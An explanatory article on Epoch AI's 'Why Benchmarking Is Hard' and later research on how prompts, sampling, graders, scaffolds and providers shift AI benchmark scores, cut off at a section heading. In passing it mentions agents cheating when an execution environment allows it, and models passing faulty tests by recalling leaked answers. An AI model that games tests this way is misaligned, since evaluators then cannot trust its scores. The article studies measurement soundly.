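# Epoch AI's 2025 report "Why Benchmarking Is Hard"

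## What the report is and how it was received

*Why Benchmarking Is Hard* is a short report about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to measure what AI models can do. The research organisation Epoch AI published it online in December 2025, no later than the 27th. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, independent organisations collect the scores into tables, and researchers and the public use those tables to judge how fast AI is moving. Epoch AI argues that the scores are hard to compare because each depends on how the evaluator (whoever ran the benchmark) set up the test and accessed the model. Most readers would conclude that a model with 80% on a benchmark is better than one with 76%, but the two scores may come from different setups.

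"Why Benchmarking Is Hard" is a post in Gradient Updates, a weekly newsletter that Epoch AI keeps separate from its formal reports and papers and describes as "shorter, more opinionated commentary". Posts express their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's. This one contains more measurement than that description suggests. The authors tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, through a range of companies that serve them, and published the data. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies, paid for the credits used on its platform. Epoch states that it kept full editorial control, and the faults listed in the post include several on routes through OpenRouter.

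Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, did at least part of the work. In a 2026 talk, *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, Brand described the report's tests of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as "experiments that I've run". The report also relies on Brand and Denain's earlier review of a coding benchmark, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), for its evidence about AI agents.

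### The Benchmarking Hub

Epoch has a practical stake in the question because it publishes benchmark scores itself. Its Benchmarking Hub, a free public database, opened in November 2024. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes how the organisation rebuilt it three months later on Inspect, an open-source testing library from the UK government. For most of the benchmarks that Epoch runs, visitors can now open a run and read the prompt, the model's response and the score for each question.

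Epoch AI runs some of the Hub's benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond (science questions), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). It copies other results from official leaderboards and primary sources, often because the tests would cost too much to repeat. It relies on the benchmarks' creators to check the submissions behind these copied results, and it concedes that it knows less about how those evaluations were done.

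In its own question-and-answer tests, Epoch tries to keep the settings constant. It leaves the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, at the default for each model's API (the interface programs use to send text to a model and get a reply). It sends no system prompt (standing instructions that can precede a question) and asks the model to reason step by step without showing it worked examples. Because a model can give different answers to the same question, Epoch repeats the tests, 16 times for most models on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Its charts show a margin of one standard error on either side of the mean.

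Epoch AI's benchmark scores do not always match those that others report. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch believes that different settings caused the gap but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature they used. A gap that large seems unusual. In a wider comparison of models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch found that most developers' own GPQA Diamond scores were close to its independent results.

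Other researchers use these numbers, so a flawed run could affect their work too. Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took all their benchmark data from the Hub to place many models on one scale. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the Hub's SWE-bench Verified runs when it asked software maintainers whether they would accept fixes that had passed the automatic tests.

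### The three benchmarks

"Why Benchmarking Is Hard" uses GPQA Diamond as its running example, partly because so little can go wrong with it. The benchmark has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25% and each question is worth about half a percentage point. Epoch AI now considers GPQA saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it hardly distinguishes between them.

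SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, meaning that the model uses tools over many steps instead of giving a single answer. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a real reported bug, then looks through the files and edits them to fix it. The project's unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, determine whether the fix worked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped vet the tasks, with three reviewing each one, but Epoch still puts the error rate at 5 to 10%.

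Brand and Denain thought SWE-bench Verified was one of the best public tests of coding agents, though limited to simple bug fixes in familiar projects. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create the benchmark, stopped using it to measure the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that models had been trained on material from the benchmark. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

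In tau-bench, the model plays a customer-service agent who has to look things up in a database and solve a customer's problem. A language model also plays the customer. Epoch AI used the retail version, with GLM-4.6 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI in both roles, so a fault in the service running that model could disrupt either side of the conversation.

### From question to score

The post divides an evaluator's choices into benchmark setup, which covers how the test runs, and model access, which covers how the evaluator reaches the model. Running a single GPQA Diamond question involves most of these choices.

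The evaluator first places the question in a prompt template, a fixed wording that tells the model what to do and often how to format its answer, and chooses the temperature and other sampling settings. A software development kit (SDK) then sends the text to an API. Some evaluators connect to each service separately. Others use an aggregator, such as OpenRouter or the software library LiteLLM, which offers one interface to many services. This saves work but adds another layer of code that could contain bugs.

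The request finally reaches the provider, the company whose machines run the model. An open-weight model may be available from a dozen or more providers, all selling nominally the same thing. Each provider decides for itself which program runs the model, how that program formats a conversation, what hardware to use, and how to split the model across several processors. The evaluator sees little of this. When the reply comes back, a grader (here a few lines of pattern-matching code) looks for the letter of the chosen option and marks it right or wrong. The score is the average of those marks.

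Agentic benchmarks also need a scaffold and an execution environment. The scaffold is the software that runs the model as an agent. It sends a prompt, executes the command in the model's reply, returns the output, and repeats. The commands run in the execution environment, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. Each repetition requires another call through the API and the provider, so access to the model can fail at many more points during one SWE-bench task than during one science question.

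The authors do not think that all of these choices matter equally.

| Group | Choice | The authors' view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark setup | Prompt and sampling settings | Typically small for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks; prompts can matter a good deal on agentic ones |
| Benchmark setup | Scaffold | Very large on agentic benchmarks, especially for weaker models |
| Benchmark setup | Execution environment | Usually little, unless it breaks or lets the agent cheat |
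| Benchmark setup | Scoring | Sizable where a second model grades the answers or plays a user |
| Model access | API and SDK | Can hide part of what a model can do |
| Model access | Aggregator | Can add bugs of its own |
| Model access | Provider | Very large for open-weight models, and worse for new ones |
| Model access | Deployment | Small but measurable for the split across processors |

"Why Benchmarking Is Hard" says that the scaffold has the "single biggest impact on the overall performance", but later calls the provider the biggest factor of variance in evaluation results. These claims are compatible if they apply to different situations. A scaffold matters when the model runs as an agent, and it changes how well a working model performs. The choice of provider matters mostly for open-weight models, and much of its effect comes from failures such as refused requests and answers that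 stop halfway. Both factors have little effect when someone tests a closed model on multiple-choice questions through its developer's own API.

"Why Benchmarking Is Hard" concludes that many choices that seem harmless individually can add up over the whole chain until the result differs substantially from the developer's own figure. This claim is less well supported. It is plausible, and probably right for an agent running on a badly served model, but the post doesn't measure the combined effect. Its provider tests change only the provider, which is the correct way to isolate one cause but can't show how several combine. The authors also observe that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match independent ones, so the small differences have not added up to much on the benchmark they examine most closely.

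"Why Benchmarking Is Hard" makes a stronger case that evaluators bear the burden of faulty APIs. They can choose the prompt and the scaffold, but they can't fix a provider's API. To check whether a provider serves an open-weight model properly, they have to try to reproduce known scores, which takes time and money that hobbyists and academics often lack. It also delays results in the weeks after a release, when people most want them.

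### Reception

The post drew little published comment. The AI news site The Decoder covered it in January 2026, under the headline *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The authors do not claim this. They call benchmarks crucial and use the word "broken" only for an execution environment that has failed. The article otherwise followed the post fairly closely, but it reported that a single model's score moved between 74 and 80% as the settings changed without including the authors' remark that these differences were not statistically significant. It also reminded readers that OpenAI had secretly funded FrontierMath, Epoch's own mathematics benchmark, a fact that bears on Epoch's independence.

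Few, if any, other researchers replied directly to the report. One personal blog, *State of Benchmarks*, discussed its finding on scaffolds. The blog lists three leading models of the time with scores of 80.9%, 80.0% and 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that such differences come mostly from scaffolding and noise. Brand made a similar argument in a 2026 essay, writing that benchmarks still show large differences between models well, but that gaps of 1 to 3% are within the margin of error.

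In May 2026, Brand went through the same chain of choices in a talk to software engineers at Big Techday, a conference of the consulting firm TNG. TNG's *Insights from Big Techday 26* (2026) sums up the talk as a call to interpret results with care. Brand put it more strongly on stage: "you can't compare any score to any score run by someone else". It is not obvious how this fits with the essay's view that large differences are trustworthy, since a large enough gap should survive a change of evaluator. Brand also said that a change of scaffold alone had moved one model's score by 15 points, which Brand equated with six to nine months of progress. So on agentic benchmarks, a gap between two scores is trustworthy only if it is larger than 15 points or if both scores come from one evaluator who kept the settings the same.

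The talk also put more emphasis on poor elicitation, which means failing to set a model up so that it shows its best. In the post, this comes up mainly as a reason to pick the right API, but by May Brand was calling it the biggest problem with benchmarks.

Meanwhile, other people were criticising benchmarks for problems that the post does not discuss. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases and found that developers often report different benchmarks, with GPQA Diamond among the few in wide use. When two developers report different benchmarks, readers cannot compare their scores, however carefully each ran its tests. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, took a view closer to The Decoder's headline. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science,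 Not a Dark Art*, he said he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. That same month, Epoch announced an initiative to audit benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) presented to the organisation's subscribers in *The Epoch Brief*.

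## Prompts, sampling settings and grading

GPQA Diamond came with its own code for running the test, but evaluators no longer use it. They usually rewrite the benchmark inside larger software that can run many models on many tests. Epoch AI compared four of these rewrites: lm-evaluation-harness, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI; OpenAI's simple-evals; the code OpenAI published for gpt-oss; and openbench, from the chip company Groq. All four use the same questions and answer options but differ in the prompt template, the system message and the default temperature.

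| Implementation | Wording around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Asks for the correct answer and adds "Let's think step by step"; sets no answer format | None | 0.0 for models reached through an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Asks the model to think step by step and to end with a line giving the letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
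| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Asks only for the letter of the chosen option | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Asks for a last line giving the letter, without asking for reasoning | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Some of these differences are carried over from older code. Openbench took its system message from simple-evals, which OpenAI stopped updating for new models in July 2025. OpenAI's newer gpt-oss code does not include that message. In November 2025 Xceron (2025), an openbench contributor, proposed removing it from openbench too. A project member preferred to leave the existing test alone, because people rely on it to compare scores over time, and suggested adding a separate variant. Xceron replied that openbench's version was the real variant, since the gpt-oss code followed industry practice. Both had a point, because the old prompt keeps openbench's scores comparable with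 each other but makes them harder to compare with scores from elsewhere.

Xceron also measured the change on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models. Without the system message and at temperature 1.0, the score over four runs rose from 61.7% to 64.7%. The two scores had standard errors of 3.0 and 4.7 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

### The gpt-oss experiment

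Epoch AI ran a similar test with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, the setting at which the model generates the most reasoning before it answers. The average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and temperature changed. Epoch AI did not consider the differences statistically significant, because the benchmark has so few questions.

Six points on a test of 198 questions is about 12 questions. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays by chance. For a single run it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. With p near 0.77, that is about 3 points. If two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, or about 4.2 points. By convention, a gap is significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which is a little over 8 points here, so a gap of six points is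 not significant. Epoch also saw scores vary by about as much when it kept the implementation the same.

Prompts and temperatures could still affect scores, because a comparison this noisy would detect a real 6-point difference between settings only about three times in ten. The Decoder left out the caveat about statistical significance, which made an inconclusive result look like a demonstrated effect.

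Repeating the test reduces the noise in a score but can't eliminate it. Epoch follows the statistical method in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which separates two sources of noise. The model may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next, and a different set of 198 questions might have suited it better. Repeat runs average out only the noise from the model's varying answers. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 55%, a single run would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Epoch still reported 3 points after 16 runs.

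A question-by-question comparison would be a more sensitive test. Both settings are tested on the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Suppose one setting gets 12 more questions right in total. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the setting got 12 questions right that the other missed and missed none that the other got right, but it could easily be due to chance if those counts were 41 and 29. The two percentages would be the same in both cases.

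By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks would reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.2 points to 3.0, which would make a gap of 6 points just about significant. Two runs of the same model may well be more correlated than that. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and extremes lie further apart by chance than the results of two settings chosen in advance. Epoch doesn't describe a question-by-question comparison for gpt-oss, so its data may still contain a real effect of a few points.

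GPQA Diamond is now saturated. In November 2026, OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* page listed Gemini 4 Argon first, with 96.5%. At that score, the standard error for one run is only about 1.3 points, but a better model could answer at most about seven more questions correctly.

### Temperature and reasoning effort

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0, EleutherAI's default, to get rid of the noise. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so a 60% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. The answers no longer vary between runs, but the score depends more heavily on which questions are in the test, and this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot remove. In another example, the average score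 also changes, from 67% to 75%.

In practice, runs can differ even at temperature 0. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified ten times per configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6 points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature 0. Rounding in the arithmetic, and the way servers batch requests and split up the work, can change a word early in a run. That may lead an agent to take a different step and end up with a different solution.

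They also found that temperature can matter a great deal for one model and not at all for another. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview, a Qwen model trained further for coding, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. DeepSWE-preview's 11-point difference over ten runs is much stronger evidence than anything in the gpt-oss experiment.

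Lowering the temperature can also raise scores. Brand said in the May 2026 talk that the largest open-weight Qwen model gained 3 points when the temperature went from 1 to the recommended 0.6. Brand called this a relative gain of 10%, which implies a starting score near 30%, so the benchmark was probably much harder for the model than GPQA Diamond. Brand gave no margin of error, and 3 points could be noise on a small test. Developers recommend different temperatures for different models, so an evaluator who tries to treat models equally by using one temperature will run some of them at a setting their developers don't recommend.

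Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for many closed models. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, leaves the temperature unset for every model because some, such as OpenAI's o3, do not let evaluators change it while the model is reasoning. Evaluators can often choose the reasoning effort instead, which affects GPQA Diamond scores much more than the prompt differences Epoch tested. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model scores 67.1% at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high. If a table omits the effort level, readers can therefore underestimate a model by 13 points.

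### Developers' scores and independent scores

To compare developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own, Epoch AI used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
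| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. The developer's score is higher for six of the eight models, but eight coin tosses give six or more heads about one time in seven. (Mistral published no score, so Epoch used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed.) The check could catch large exaggerations, but with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer could have overstated a score by 3 points without being noticed.

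*VeRA* (2026), a project that generates new variants of benchmark questions, also reports scores on the original GPQA Diamond, averaged over five runs. GPT-5 scored 81.9% at high effort and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.1%, each about 4 points below the developer's figure and nearly 3 below Epoch's. These results agree reasonably well for three separate evaluators, but the differences are too large to justify ranking two models whose scores are 2 points apart and come from different sources.

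The scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ much more. Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch 55%, a gap of about 20 questions. That is more than three times Epoch's standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model is not in the table of eight because Epoch included only each developer's best. Epoch now considers prompts a minor factor for reasoning models on simple tests, but this model predates those models, so the prompt may have mattered more. Like Epoch, OpenAI did not know the prompts behind other companies' scores, and simple-evals lists the prompt for every competitor's model as "unknown".

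### How graders fail

The pattern-matching grader for GPQA Diamond costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. On its Hub, Epoch AI gives no points unless the reply contains the word "Answer" followed by the correct letter. Yi-34B-Chat and one small Mistral model scored 15%, and another Mistral model scored 13%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores partly measure whether a model follows formatting instructions.

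Evaluators can loosen the pattern, but scores before and after the change are no longer strictly comparable. OpenAI made such a change for GPQA in simple-evals and mentions it only in a footnote. Running the test more often does not solve this problem. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that repairing a prompt or an answer parser corrects systematic error but not the variation between runs.

Some versions of the test take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, instead of reading a written one. This removes the formatting problem but requires access to the probabilities. The blog post *What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* describes an attempt to run one of EleutherAI's GPQA tests on GPT-4o mini. The run stopped with an error because OpenAI's chat API does not supply those probabilities.

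When a correct answer can take many forms, evaluators often use a second model as the grader. In SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the grader extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the correct one. Brand described a similar method for legal work: a lawyer lists what a good answer must contain, and a model checks the answer for each item. A weak grader may reject a correct answer because of its wording, or accept a wrong one that sounds right. Two evaluators with different graders can therefore give the same reply different marks.

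In tau-bench, the second model plays the customer, so it affects the conversation as well as the result. If it leaves out a detail the agent needs, the agent may fail a task it could have solved. Epoch does not quantify this effect.

SWE-bench Verified grades solutions with test suites rather than a second model, but the tests can still reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no serious faults, 16% is well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%.

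The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a model can fix the bug correctly and still fail because it gave the function a different name. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covers only one of the three bugs that its tests check.

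Faulty tests also reward models that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later software version. Without such knowledge or a lucky guess, a model would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

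In March 2026, METR looked for the opposite error by asking whether code that passes the tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. To adjust for this strictness, METR expressed the models' results as a share of the human rate. The maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

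Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

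OpenAI had reported that tests rejected valid patches, but METR found little sign of this. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and judged that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be more common. METR's sample was also small and not random, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have real faults as well.

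Faults in a test suite affect every evaluator who uses it, so they do not explain why two evaluators get different scores for the same model. These faults can still mislead a reader who compares two models. In METR's study, for example, GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the automatic score does not measure.

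## Scaffolds and execution environments

The tests in SWE-bench Verified check only the finished patch. To produce that patch, the model reads files and runs commands only through the scaffold, so two evaluators may test the same model on the same bug under quite different conditions.

### One task, step by step

In Epoch AI's current version of the benchmark, the opening prompt describes the bug and the project's code, lists the available tools and sets a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It also tells the model not to change the tests, because the grader uses the original ones.

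Epoch's scaffold gives the model a bash tool for running commands and two editing tools modelled on Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Each call sends the whole conversation so far back to the model, so total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. After each turn, the scaffold reminds the model how many tokens are left. After 2 million new tokens, or 20 million cached (stored and reused) tokens, the model must submit its code as it stands. Epoch has seen models reach these limits only when something went wrong, such as getting stuck repeating themselves.

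The SWE-bench team's mini-SWE-agent is simpler, with bash as its only tool. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes a version in which each model reply must contain a short thought and exactly one command block. If the reply has the wrong format or the command takes too long, the scaffold adds an error message to the conversation and continues. The run ends when the model prints a fixed marker to show that it has finished, or when it reaches a limit on cost or steps. The older SWE-agent has more complex tools, including a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that checks the code for mistakes.

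### How much the scaffold changes the score

A model can use a tool only if it writes its request in the format the scaffold requires. In their 2025 review, Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the SWE-agent tools in Epoch's earlier scaffold. A model that failed in this way failed the task, even if it could have fixed the bug. Developers also train their models with particular tools. Brand gave the example of OpenAI, which trains its latest GPT model in Codex, its own coding product. In another scaffold, that model has to work with tools it has never seen.

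Unfamiliar tools may explain part of the largest gap in the review. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, but DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. Agentless takes the model through fixed steps: find the faulty code, repair it, and check the repair. It has no open-ended loop, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. A model that is bad at calling tools would lose fewer points with this scaffold. In December 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a third score of 44.6% for the model.

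In two smaller examples from the report, GPT-4o's score rose from 23% with SWE-agent to 33.2% with Agentless, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. Brand and Denain concluded that a score on this benchmark reflects the scaffold as much as the model. But some scaffolds generate several solutions and pick the best, so a higher score may partly come from extra attempts.

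The December report put the difference at up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI attributed both gaps to "simply switching the scaffold". Brand's later account shows, however, that the Kimi figures were published scores from three sources, not results from an experiment that changed only the scaffold. The sources were an organisation that Brand called the US center for AI safety, the benchmark's creators (using mini-SWE-agent), and Moonshot itself.

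The first source was probably CAISI, not the non-profit Center for AI Safety. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking 56.2%. Adding 15 points gives about 71%, which fits the range of roughly 55 to 72% that The Decoder reported for Epoch's chart.

The three organisations may well have used different token limits, time limits or providers as well as different scaffolds. Chance also affects scores, and Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of up to 6 points between runs with identical settings. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 15-point gap, but the scaffold's effect could be several points smaller than 15. Brand did not explain where the GPT-5 figures came from.

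Scores from different evaluators who used the same scaffold are closer together. With mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on the benchmark's own leaderboard and 60.8% in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% in the survey's table and 76.4% in Vals AI's tests. This suggests, though from only two models, that the scaffold causes a good part of the larger gaps.

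The evaluation setup does not shift every model's score in the same direction. Vals AI's scores with mini-SWE-agent are higher than CAISI's for GPT-5 (69.0% against 63.0%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (60.2% against 56.2%), but lower for gpt-oss (33.6% against 42.6%). Readers therefore cannot convert one evaluator's scores into another's by adding a fixed number of points.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further than Epoch, arguing that on long tasks, when the models are about equally capable, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model does. They cite Epoch's 11 and 15 points as the effect of the scaffold alone, which is a stronger claim than the sources of the Kimi figures can support. Their other examples include Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified fell from 68% to 34%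 when evaluators replaced SWE-agent with a general-purpose scaffold. They say an experiment that varied both models and scaffolds would prove them wrong if it found that the models made the bigger difference.

In October, Dan, Da and colleagues tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks, with the same time limit and network restrictions (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026).

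| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

Differences between models accounted for 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and differences between scaffolds for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

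This counts against a general claim that scaffolds matter more than models, but it is a weaker test of the case Zhang and colleagues had in mind. Much of the difference between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly the weakest of the three. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are about equally good, and which one scores higher depends on the scaffold. Kimi K3 leads in two scaffolds and GLM-5.3 leads in Pi, but every lead is under 2 points, so the change of order could be chance. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a scaffold to improve them. The result for Inkling fits Epoch's view that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

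### A standard scaffold or the developer's own

Epoch says a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out what the best models can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the tuning.

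Testing a model with a standard scaffold can greatly underestimate its ability. Brand's example was ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the model has to work out for itself. The official scoring doesn't allow scaffolds, because the organisers expected people to build specialised ones just to win. One model scored 0% under those rules. Someone then ran it in Codex for more than 12 hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, and it solved 61% of the public games.

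Products are harder to reproduce and compare. Epoch AI notes that, on a related benchmark of command-line tasks, some products set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways the evaluator cannot correct. Standard scaffolds also change. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from mini-SWE-agent 1.x and 2.x may not be comparable, because the older releases read commands from the model's text and the newer ones use tool calls.

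Recent results cast doubt on the idea that a model performs best in its developer's own product. The table adds scores from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and from *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of 53 engineering tasks on software for serving AI models. The models are roughly in order of release.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard scaffold (%) | Developer's scaffold (%) | Source |
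|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 63.7 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2 | 76.2 | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9 | 55.4 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 82.6 | 76.4 | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 85.8 | Vals AI |
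| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 73.6 | *SWE-Serve* |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 69.8 | *SWE-Serve* |

The developer's scaffold scored higher in the first three rows and lower in the last four, which cover the newer models. Of those last four gaps, only GPT-5.5's 6-point deficit looks too large to be due to chance. The two on SWE-Serve amount to one task and three tasks.

One possible reason is that the products stop sooner. At Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.8 took about nine and a half minutes and \$1.92 per task in mini-SWE-agent, but just over two minutes and \$0.67 in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 was also faster and cheaper in Codex. A company that sells a coding agent has reason to make it quick and cheap, even if it solves slightly fewer tasks. But cost doesn't explain every case. On SWE-Serve, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex and did about as well.

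Evaluators can publish scores from both a common scaffold and a range of agents instead of choosing between them. The SWE-bench site has one leaderboard on which every model uses mini-SWE-agent and another that is open to all agents. Epoch now runs some models in Claude Code and Codex as well as in its own scaffold.

### Epoch's rebuilt test

Epoch's own scores changed considerably when it rebuilt its version of SWE-bench Verified. On 12 February 2026 it released version 2.0.0, with a new scaffold, new execution environments and new token limits, and retested key models. The next day it added Claude Code and Codex. Epoch chose the new editing tools partly because many developers had adopted them and they had changed little over several generations of models, so they should be familiar to more models.

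Epoch's changelog describes the improvement in performance as "significant" but doesn't give a figure in points, and the default chart now omits all results from before version 2.0.0. Some of the new scores appear in a blog post, gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, which cites a thread by Epoch. In Epoch's new setup, according to the post, GPT-5.1 scored 68% and GPT-5.2 scored 74%. OpenAI reported 76.3% for GPT-5.1, so if these figures are right, a gap of about 8 points remained for that model even after the rebuild.

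The blog attributes that gap to the scaffold, but the evidence doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. Epoch changed the scaffold, the environments and the token limits together, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them either. The rebuild does show that an evaluator's scores can rise significantly while the models stay the same. Someone comparing an old Epoch score with a new one could mistake part of that rise for progress in AI.

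By September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first on the benchmark, with 97.0%, and had stopped testing new models on it. That score is far above the limit of about 84% implied by OpenAI's audit of faulty tests. Either the best models have memorized details from their training, or the audit was too severe. Epoch's "Flawed" label is therefore a reason to be cautious about high scores as well as small differences between scores.

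In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but it is also approaching saturation. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed about two thirds of its 731 public tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of those that remained.

### Missing tasks, time limits and hardware

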